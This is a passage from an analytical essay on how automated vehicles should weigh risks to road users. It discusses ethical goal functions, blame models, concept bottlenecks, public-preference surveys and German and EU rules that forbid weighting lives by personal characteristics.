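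Oddly, treating all three people equally produces the closest pass, perhaps partly because the scores are averaged over time. Suppose a trajectory lasts 20 seconds, the vehicle is alongside the cyclist for two seconds, and she wants 8 metres of space, the figure in the supervision study. Passing at 2 metres instead of 1 raises her average safety score by only about 0.005. If the extra metre takes the vehicle from 0.5 to 1.5 metres over the centre line, the policymaker's average falls by about 0.016, three times as much. Averaging gives little weight to the few seconds in which she could be killed. Scoring the worst moment instead, as the Munich planner does when it estimates risk, would avoid this.

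The balance factor doesn't help her either, because it is the same for every trajectory and so cannot change which one ranks first. If someone's weight is zero, all the trajectories tie at zero, but a weight of 0.01 restores the ranking and still leaves that person with almost no influence. Suryana and colleagues present the framework as a way to expose trade-offs and don't endorse breaking traffic rules. It has served that purpose here, since we can see these weaknesses only because the formulas are explicit.

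Neither study tests what happens when the perception system gets the cyclist's position wrong or fails to detect her. The attributes are mostly distances and times, which are easier to measure than responsibility, but they are only proxies for how she feels.

### What people can inspect, correct and trace

Suppose the vehicle in the first example has injured the pedestrian, and an investigator opens its log. The log records expected harms of 0.30 and 0.25, a responsibility discount of 0.10 and p = 0.55. She can see that the discount decided the outcome, because without it the vehicle would have endangered the cyclist instead.

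If the public finds this unacceptable, regulators can cut the discount to 0.05 without retraining any network. The pedestrian's figure then stays above 0.25 for any p below 1, so the vehicle would endanger the cyclist instead. The log also helps trace responsibility. Whoever approved the discount answers for that number, and the company that built and tested the perception system answers for p. These responsibilities are much harder to separate when a network outputs only a path.

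The investigator still can't tell why p was 0.55. The network may have misread the light, or it may have learned to associate dark clothing with jaywalking. If she finds that p should have been 0.1, changing the discount won't fix the problem, and she will have to retrain the network and hope it learns the right lesson. The function is readable, but the system is only partly transparent because she can't see how the network produced the function's inputs. The function still narrows the search considerably, because she knows which number to check and can test whether the network estimates it accurately across thousands of other scenes.

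Suryana and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their framework during vehicle approval without seeing a company's source code, since the framework can also score the trajectories of an end-to-end planner. Regulators could also work backwards from a chosen trajectory to the weights that would explain it. This would catch some bad choices, but a wide range of weights usually leads to the same choice, so one manoeuvre reveals little about a company's priorities. And if a network proposes only close passes, a scoring layer can only pick the least bad of them.

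In *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, Mihály Héder (2020) raises a more basic worry, that designers don't know what their vehicle will do. He observes that a human driver makes moral decisions on the spot, but an automated vehicle's designers must make them in advance, for situations they can only partly foresee. He calls this the design-time knowledge gap.

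Some of his examples are mundane. Two vehicles with identical software may have different safety records because one is pale grey and pedestrians notice it less. A computer chip slows down when it gets hot, so the vehicle may have time for fewer calculations and recognise an object less well. It could then give the same pedestrian a p of 0.55 on a cool day and 0.45 on a hot one. Braking distance depends on the road surface, and if the vehicle swerves to avoid a pedestrian, she may jump in the same direction.

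Héder concludes that designers never have enough control to "simply just code" a utilitarian or any other kind of moral behaviour. He is right about what finally happens on the road, but designers can still code how the vehicle should respond to a given set of estimates, as they did in the Munich planner. A company can promise that its vehicle will never count a passenger's injury for more than a cyclist's, though it can't promise that the cyclist won't be hurt. Most of Héder's examples apply to end-to-end vehicles too, so they are a poor reason to prefer one. They do support his advice to test how a vehicle behaves among people rather than rely on its design.

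### Networks that have to name their concepts

Some designs fall between a handwritten goal function and an opaque network. One is the concept bottleneck, in which a network must first predict a list of named concepts, such as "cyclist", "light is red" and "about to swerve". A second stage makes the decision from those predictions alone. Training rewards the network for getting both the concepts and the decision right:

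L = L_decision + λ · Σₖ L_concept,k

L_concept,k is the error on concept k, and λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the decision.

This avoids a weakness of driving models that write out an explanation but also use other information to plan a path. A bottleneck model plans the path only from the concepts, so an investigator can change "light is red" to "light is green" and see how the decision changes. She can find out which concepts matter even if nobody set their weights by hand.

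If the design represents concepts as numbers, the network can pass extra information through them. It might learn to output 0.91 for "cyclist" in the rain and 0.93 when it is dry, and the second stage might learn to use the difference. Rounding each value to yes or no would mostly prevent this, but it would also discard the vehicle's uncertainty, such as the difference between a probability of 0.55 and one of 0.95. People must also choose the concepts and label many examples of each, so a concept such as "caused the danger" would still reflect the labellers' opinions.

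Replacing the second stage with an ethical goal function produces something very close to the hybrid that Gros and colleagues want. A fully learned bottleneck instead learns its weights from the training decisions, including any bad habits in them.

### Learning a model of blame

Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, learn the probabilities and values behind a moral judgement from data, then calculate blame with a fixed formula. They take the formula from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Somewhat simplified, the blame for a bad outcome after doing one thing instead of another is:

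blame = δ · (N − max(Δc, 0)) / N

Here δ is how much the action raised the probability of the outcome, or zero if it did not raise it. Δc is how much more the alternative would have cost, and N controls how much that extra cost excuses the action. When there are several alternatives, the highest result is used.

Hammond and Belle use the formula to judge a decision-maker, but one could also apply it to a pedestrian. Suppose stepping into the road gives her a 40 per cent chance of being hit, and waiting gives her a 2 per cent chance. If waiting has a cost of 0, her blame is 0.38. If an attacker is chasing her and waiting has a cost of 0.9, then with N = 1 her blame is 0.038. The formula can therefore lower the blame for someone who is running for her life, which the Munich planner's reachable sets cannot do. But this works only if the vehicle has information about the attacker.

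The learned part is a probability model that can include written logical rules, such as "nobody can be on both tracks at once". The rules make calculation faster by excluding impossible situations. In a trolley problem experiment with 23 yes-or-no variables, they cut the number of possible combinations from more than eight million to 180. Real traffic has far more variables, and calculation time can grow exponentially with their number.

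That experiment used 360 survey answers, which would come from 12 people if each person answered all 30 scenarios. The model's most likely choice matched the majority's in every scenario, though this mostly shows that it had learned the survey answers. The model infers what people value by assuming that they choose an option more often the better they expect it to turn out. Hammond and Belle checked this assumption against players' own reports in a separate dataset from a management game, and found no clear link between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the result. They suggest possible reasons, such as players misreporting their strategies, but the game data still don't support the assumption.

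Unlike an opaque network, this design gives people probabilities and costs they can read and a definition of blame they can dispute. It also spares them from setting a value for every outcome themselves, as they would have to with a hand-weighted function. It still depends on perception, though. The model must learn from complete yes-or-no data, and Hammond and Belle didn't try it on driving.

When they did add uncertainty about a scene, it directly affected the verdict. In one case, a runaway trolley is heading for about a hundred people, and someone can divert it towards five distant figures who may be strangers or his own family. If he diverts it, raising the probability that they are his family from 0.3 to 0.6 raises his blame for the family's deaths from 0.264 to 0.554.

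## Whether public preferences should decide how vehicles behave

Whoever chooses the weights in an ethical goal function decides how much danger a cyclist should face to save a passenger one minute. Gros and colleagues want the weights to reflect society's values. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest defence of this idea. Two of its five authors, Marieke Martens and Leon Kester, also belong to the group around Gros, so the paper develops the same programme rather than supporting it independently.

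### Why society should choose

Reed and colleagues argue, in part, that if nobody sets a common goal function, each manufacturer will decide for itself how its vehicles should behave, and two brands might treat the same pedestrian differently. The developers they spoke to said they would rather have clear guidance than make these decisions themselves.

Another option is to let the passenger choose. Contissa and colleagues proposed an "Ethical Knob" with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings, each with its own insurance terms. Reed and colleagues oppose it because a passenger who picked the egoistic setting might cause a pedestrian's death that another setting would have prevented. The pedestrian, who has the most to lose, would have no say in the setting. The manufacturer would also have to decide what each setting meant in practice.

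That leaves legislators, who already make the rules of the road and answer to voters. Reed and colleagues suggest that an international body, such as the UN's forum on road traffic safety, should define a common framework. Researchers would develop goal functions within it and test them in simulation, with feedback from the public. Each country's transport ministry would then set the values, and its minister would answer for them. Manufacturers would build vehicles that score well on the national function, but could still compete on comfort or sportiness. A vehicle crossing a border would load the next country's function, and its owner could not alter either country's function.

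Public acceptance is also a practical reason to consider people's preferences. In Connected Automated Driving's *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles* (2023), Nick Reed says that developers are overlooking whether the communities affected by automated vehicles will come to appreciate them. However, acceptance doesn't guarantee legitimacy. For example, a town where few people cycle might happily accept vehicles that pass cyclists too closely.

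### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Reed and colleagues examined responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales to see whether ordinary traffic rules, rather than public preferences, could govern how vehicles behave. The 178 respondents included manufacturers, police forces, law firms, charities and private individuals. The commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement.

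Some respondents would never allow speeding, and some worried that any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it in particular cases, such as to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, and some proposed allowing it for at most 5 or 10 seconds. Most would let a vehicle mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would accept this to make way for an emergency vehicle, but only about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving.

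Reed and colleagues conclude that fixed rules can't resolve such cases and that vehicles need an ethical goal function. The disagreement would remain, and defining the function would require more exact answers than the respondents gave. Someone who would allow mounting the pavement "as a last resort" would have to specify how much danger to a person in the road justifies a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the pavement. Having to answer could be useful, but the consultation didn't collect such answers.

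Reed and colleagues also mention an online poll at a 2021 conference, in which everyone in the audience agreed that AI should put safety above goals such as comfort and travel time. But a vehicle that never traded any safety for travel time would hardly ever move, so the hard part is deciding how much risk a shorter journey is worth.

### From what people want to what is right

Even if a large, representative survey found that most people want vehicles to protect a child over a pensioner, it wouldn't follow that vehicles ought to do so. Kim and colleagues base their objection on this gap between "is" and "ought". They adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's modest version of the principle, under which no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a relevantly moral conclusion.

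One can close the gap by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever those are. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but ask what facts could justify the new premise. Another survey couldn't justify it, because the same gap would remain.

Kim and colleagues give Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, as an example of what can go wrong. When some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Replacing the public with experts wouldn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues cite research in which professional ethicists' judgements about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as everyone else's.

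They propose starting from ethical principles and using surveys only to establish facts. A system's rules take the form of action plans, each consisting of an action and the reasons for it. For each plan, a principle generates a "test proposition", a claim that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. They use three principles:

- **Generalisation.** The reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose a developer programs an ambulance to use its siren whenever this would save time, even on routine trips. If research shows that drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan fails.
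- **Utility.** The action must do at least as much good as any alternative that satisfies the other principles. In some places, drivers expect cars from side streets to push into moving traffic, and make room for them. Elsewhere, this would probably cause a crash, so waiting for a gap does more good.
- **Autonomy.** Nobody may adopt a plan that they must rationally believe conflicts with another person's ethical plans, unless that person has given informed consent.

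The utility test can be written as:

u(C, A) ≥ u(C, A′) for every permitted alternative A′

Here C is the circumstances, A is the planned action and u is the total expected good for everyone affected. Public opinion about pushing into traffic matters because it affects how other drivers will react, and therefore the value of u. It is evidence about the consequences of the action, but it does not decide whether the action is right.

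The autonomy principle also involves consent, which Gros and colleagues omit from their list of attributes. Kim and colleagues apply this principle to a pedestrian who dashes in front of a car while another driver follows closely behind. Braking might or might not cause a rear-end crash, so it is compatible with the plans of the driver behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with any plan that requires the pedestrian to avoid death or serious injury, so the car should brake.

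That is probably the right answer, but the test requires only that a harmless outcome be possible, however improbable. Suppose braking had a 99 per cent chance of killing a motorcyclist behind, and not braking was certain to break the pedestrian's leg. Taken literally, the principle would still require the car to brake. For a vehicle that works with probabilities, someone has to choose how likely the harmless outcome must be.

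Kim and colleagues don't try to defend their principles in detail or claim the list is complete. They note that one could replace total utility with a rule that favours whoever is worst off. People who agree that ethics should start from principles can therefore still disagree about which principles to put in a vehicle.

### The best reply from a non-normative framework

Reed and colleagues describe augmented utilitarianism as a scaffold "left blank" for society to fill in. Its defenders can therefore say that it only gives a society a way to write down its decisions, and doesn't infer what is right from what people prefer.

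They still need a reason for vehicles to follow those decisions, and the most promising one is political. People who disagree about a rule but must all live with it should have a fair say in making it. This moral claim concerns who may decide, not which decision is correct. A speed limit that a parliament sets too high is still the law until someone changes it. The political argument doesn't treat the survey results as moral truths, so the is–ought objection has much less force against it.

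However, anyone who uses this defence must give up the non-normative label and can claim less for the vehicles. Reed and colleagues suggest that after a collision, a manufacturer could use the goal function to show that its vehicle acted "safely and ethically" by society's standard. The manufacturer could show that the vehicle followed a legitimate decision, but that decision might have been unjust.

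The political argument also supports only a fair procedure, and a discrete choice experiment isn't one. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their Dutch sample is culturally specific. The 87 people whose choices they analysed had no authority to decide for anyone else, and the study didn't include the kind of group debate that Reed and colleagues want. Even a fair majority vote needs limits. If 90 per cent of a population never cycled, they could vote to save themselves time even if this harmed the 10 per cent who did.

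### Dilemmas as benchmarks

LaCroix objects to researchers using moral dilemmas as benchmarks. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset together with a measure of how well a system performs on it. An image classifier can be right or wrong about whether a picture shows a cat, but scoring a driving algorithm against the Moral Machine data measures only how closely it agrees, on average, with the people who answered.

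He thinks this misunderstands what dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 in a discussion of abortion. Most people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but pushing someone to his death for the same result, as in the footbridge dilemma, seems wrong. Comparing the cases helps philosophers look for a difference that explains the two reactions. Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people usually outweigh duties to help them. The thought experiment doesn't establish that diverting the trolley is right, and LaCroix says that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

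An anti-realist, who denies that there are objective moral facts, could reply that agreement with people is the best measure available. LaCroix grants this but says it doesn't address the problem, which is that researchers often present agreement as if it measured ethics. A company could then advertise a vehicle as "ethical" because it scores well on a set of trolley problems.

His criticism of the labelling seems right. Gros and colleagues report that their models predict 63.8 per cent of people's choices, but predicting more of them wouldn't make the vehicle more ethical. However, "no right answer by design" is too strong for some of the scenarios in these studies. The Moral Machine also asked whether to spare humans or pets, and most people would think it a mistake to save a cat instead of a child.

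The objection applies more strongly when Gros and colleagues convert choices between bad outcomes into weights for a vehicle to follow, because they are then treating volunteers' answers as a standard of correct behaviour. It applies less when they vary a scenario and ask volunteers which considerations matter and why, since they are then using dilemmas much as philosophers do.

### Whether votes can produce moral knowledge

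Etienne (2020), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, warns against using the Moral Machine for normative ends, writing that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Rigley (2022), in a summary with the same title, reports several reasons for the warning. The players were disproportionately tech-savvy, their clicks may not have reflected their considered views, and they responded at first sight instead of reasoning about what was right.

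As a general claim about voting, this isn't quite true. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet considered n people (an odd number) who vote independently on a question with a correct answer. If each has a probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is:

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. A majority vote can be reliable even when each voter is barely informed. If p is 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent of the time.

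But if p is below 0.5, the same arithmetic makes the majority more likely to be wrong as the number of voters grows. If p is 0.49, a majority of 10,001 voters is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Votes also aren't independent when people share a prejudice, and then a larger sample doesn't help. The millions of decisions in the Moral Machine could be good evidence of moral truth only if people tended to be right about such questions, and the votes themselves can't establish that.

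Etienne also objects that people settle moral questions in real life by reasoning and debating, not by voting. This is a good argument against using raw survey data, but it supports the public deliberation that Reed and colleagues propose. Participants could learn, for example, that a weight for grieving relatives gives less protection to a child in care, and could change their minds before anyone put the weight in a vehicle.

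His other main worry is that the chain of responsibility breaks down when a vehicle, which is not a moral agent, applies an automated ethical decision. This worry is serious if the network is opaque, but less so if a named minister has approved a published function, because the public then knows whom to hold responsible for the weights. According to Rigley, Etienne opposes automated ethical decisions altogether, but she finds this part of his case less convincing. Vehicles would still distribute risk even if nobody specified how they should.

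### Vehicles with no ethics of their own

Evans and colleagues agree that a vehicle can't be a moral agent but still want engineers to constrain what it does. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and gives coffee to young men but never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, yet people would reasonably call the result discriminatory. Its designers therefore need to restrict its behaviour, even though it would never understand the restriction.

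For a vehicle, those restrictions take the form of weights in a planner, both in unavoidable crashes and on ordinary drives. In simplified form, the part of the score that covers a manoeuvre's effect on others is:

S = S_traffic + Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ

S_traffic is a penalty for breaking traffic rules, Pᵢ is a negative score for converging on road user i, and wᵢ reflects how strong that person's claim to safety is compared with the passenger's. Suppose passing a cyclist adds a 2-point penalty for proximity, while staying behind her adds a 2.5-point penalty for lost progress. The vehicle passes if the weight is 1 but stays behind if the weight is 1.5, because the proximity penalty rises to 3 points.

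Engineers could use machine learning to estimate many of the planner's settings from driving data. Evans and colleagues want them to fit the ethical weights first, using selected dilemmas, so that later tuning for smooth or efficient driving doesn't undo them. Standards would specify which collisions to allow or forbid, and people would review the valences and decision rules as laws and public expectations changed.

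Despite its title, Evans and colleagues' *Automated Driving Without Ethics* proposes something very close to what Gros and colleagues want engineers to build. The main difference is that Gros and colleagues attach weights to reasons, while Evans and colleagues attach them to people.

Evans and colleagues also have a more modest aim, which is to match what the public finds acceptable, and they don't claim to show what morality requires. This largely avoids LaCroix's complaint about labelling, but choosing the weights is still a moral decision. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that implementing a decision rule is easier than justifying it to society.

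### What companies report

Martins Martinho Bessa (2022), in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, compared the scientific literature on the ethics of automated vehicles with reports from companies developing them. Trolley problems, in which a vehicle must choose between victims, dominated the scientific literature. The company reports didn't address such dilemmas directly, though they contained hints of concern about extreme situations.

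The companies did discuss many other ethical issues, chiefly safety and cybersecurity, and they accepted that automated vehicles won't eliminate accidents. They differed over how much authority to give remote operators. Overall, they seemed to favour designs that minimise the risk of legal liability by relying on regulations, quick investigations and software that avoids collisions.

This evidence covers what companies had published by 2022, and their software may contain priorities that the reports don't mention. But if companies design for the lowest liability, courts and regulators already influence the weights indirectly. A company has a strong reason to avoid swerving into a bystander, because the lawsuit would be hard to defend. It has less reason to give a cyclist an extra half-metre if a close pass is legal and rarely leads to a claim. Clear public rules could correct this, whether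 or not they take the form of a goal function.

### Attributes that the law already excludes

Some public rules already limit how survey results could shape a vehicle's behavior. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Evans and colleagues cite Rule 9 in support of their principle that a vehicle shouldn't endanger people who had no part in creating the conflict.

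The commission's rules were advisory, but Germany put a similar limit into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The act requires an autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The European Union included a comparable ban in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets conditions for approving fully automated vehicles.

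Applied to the attributes that Gros and colleagues elicited, the German rules would probably have these effects when lives are at stake:

| Attribute | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Allowed | The system must avoid and reduce harm |
| Environmental harm, car preservation | Allowed, but below human life | Life has the highest priority |
| Fair innings | Excluded | It depends on age |
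| Social utility | Excluded | It depends on features such as profession |
| Psychological harm, judged by family status | Excluded | Family status is a personal characteristic |
| Perceived vulnerability | Mostly excluded | It depends on features such as age and disability |
| Moral responsibility | Unclear | Conduct isn't obviously a personal characteristic |
| Lottery | Not clearly excluded | It ignores personal characteristics |

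The ban applies to choices between lives. A vehicle may still slow down near a school because children might run into the road. It is less clear whether a vehicle may use someone's age to estimate how badly a collision would injure them, because the estimate concerns physical harm but would still make the choice depend on age.

The European Commission's 2020 expert report focuses on how harm is distributed. As Reed and colleagues quote it, its first recommendation is that automated vehicles should reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and to other road users, compared with conventional driving. Suppose that over a given distance, conventional cars injure ten occupants and ten people outside, while automated ones injure two occupants and twelve people outside. Total injuries fall by 30 per cent, but the automated vehicles fail the recommendation if each group counts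 separately, as its wording suggests. The fourth recommendation is to consider carefully when vehicles may break traffic rules, which is the question Reed and colleagues took up.

Germany's elected legislators have thus decided part of the specification, as Reed and colleagues wanted. But they excluded one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, the preference for saving the young. This makes sense if surveys inform legislators and basic rights limit what a majority can demand.

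The limits also affect other parts of the function. Under the choice experiment's published weights for critical situations, a child who has run into the road counts for less than a blameless adult. Deleting fair innings leaves only responsibility to separate them, and the model then predicts that 87 per cent of people would have the vehicle hit the child. Excusing young children from responsibility would fix this, but the vehicle would then be weighing lives by age. Legislators could instead remove responsibility from life-and-death choices. With the same weights, the vehicle would then severely injure the blameless pedestrian on the crosswalk to avoid killing the careless cyclist, although the original model predicts that two-thirds of people would want the opposite.
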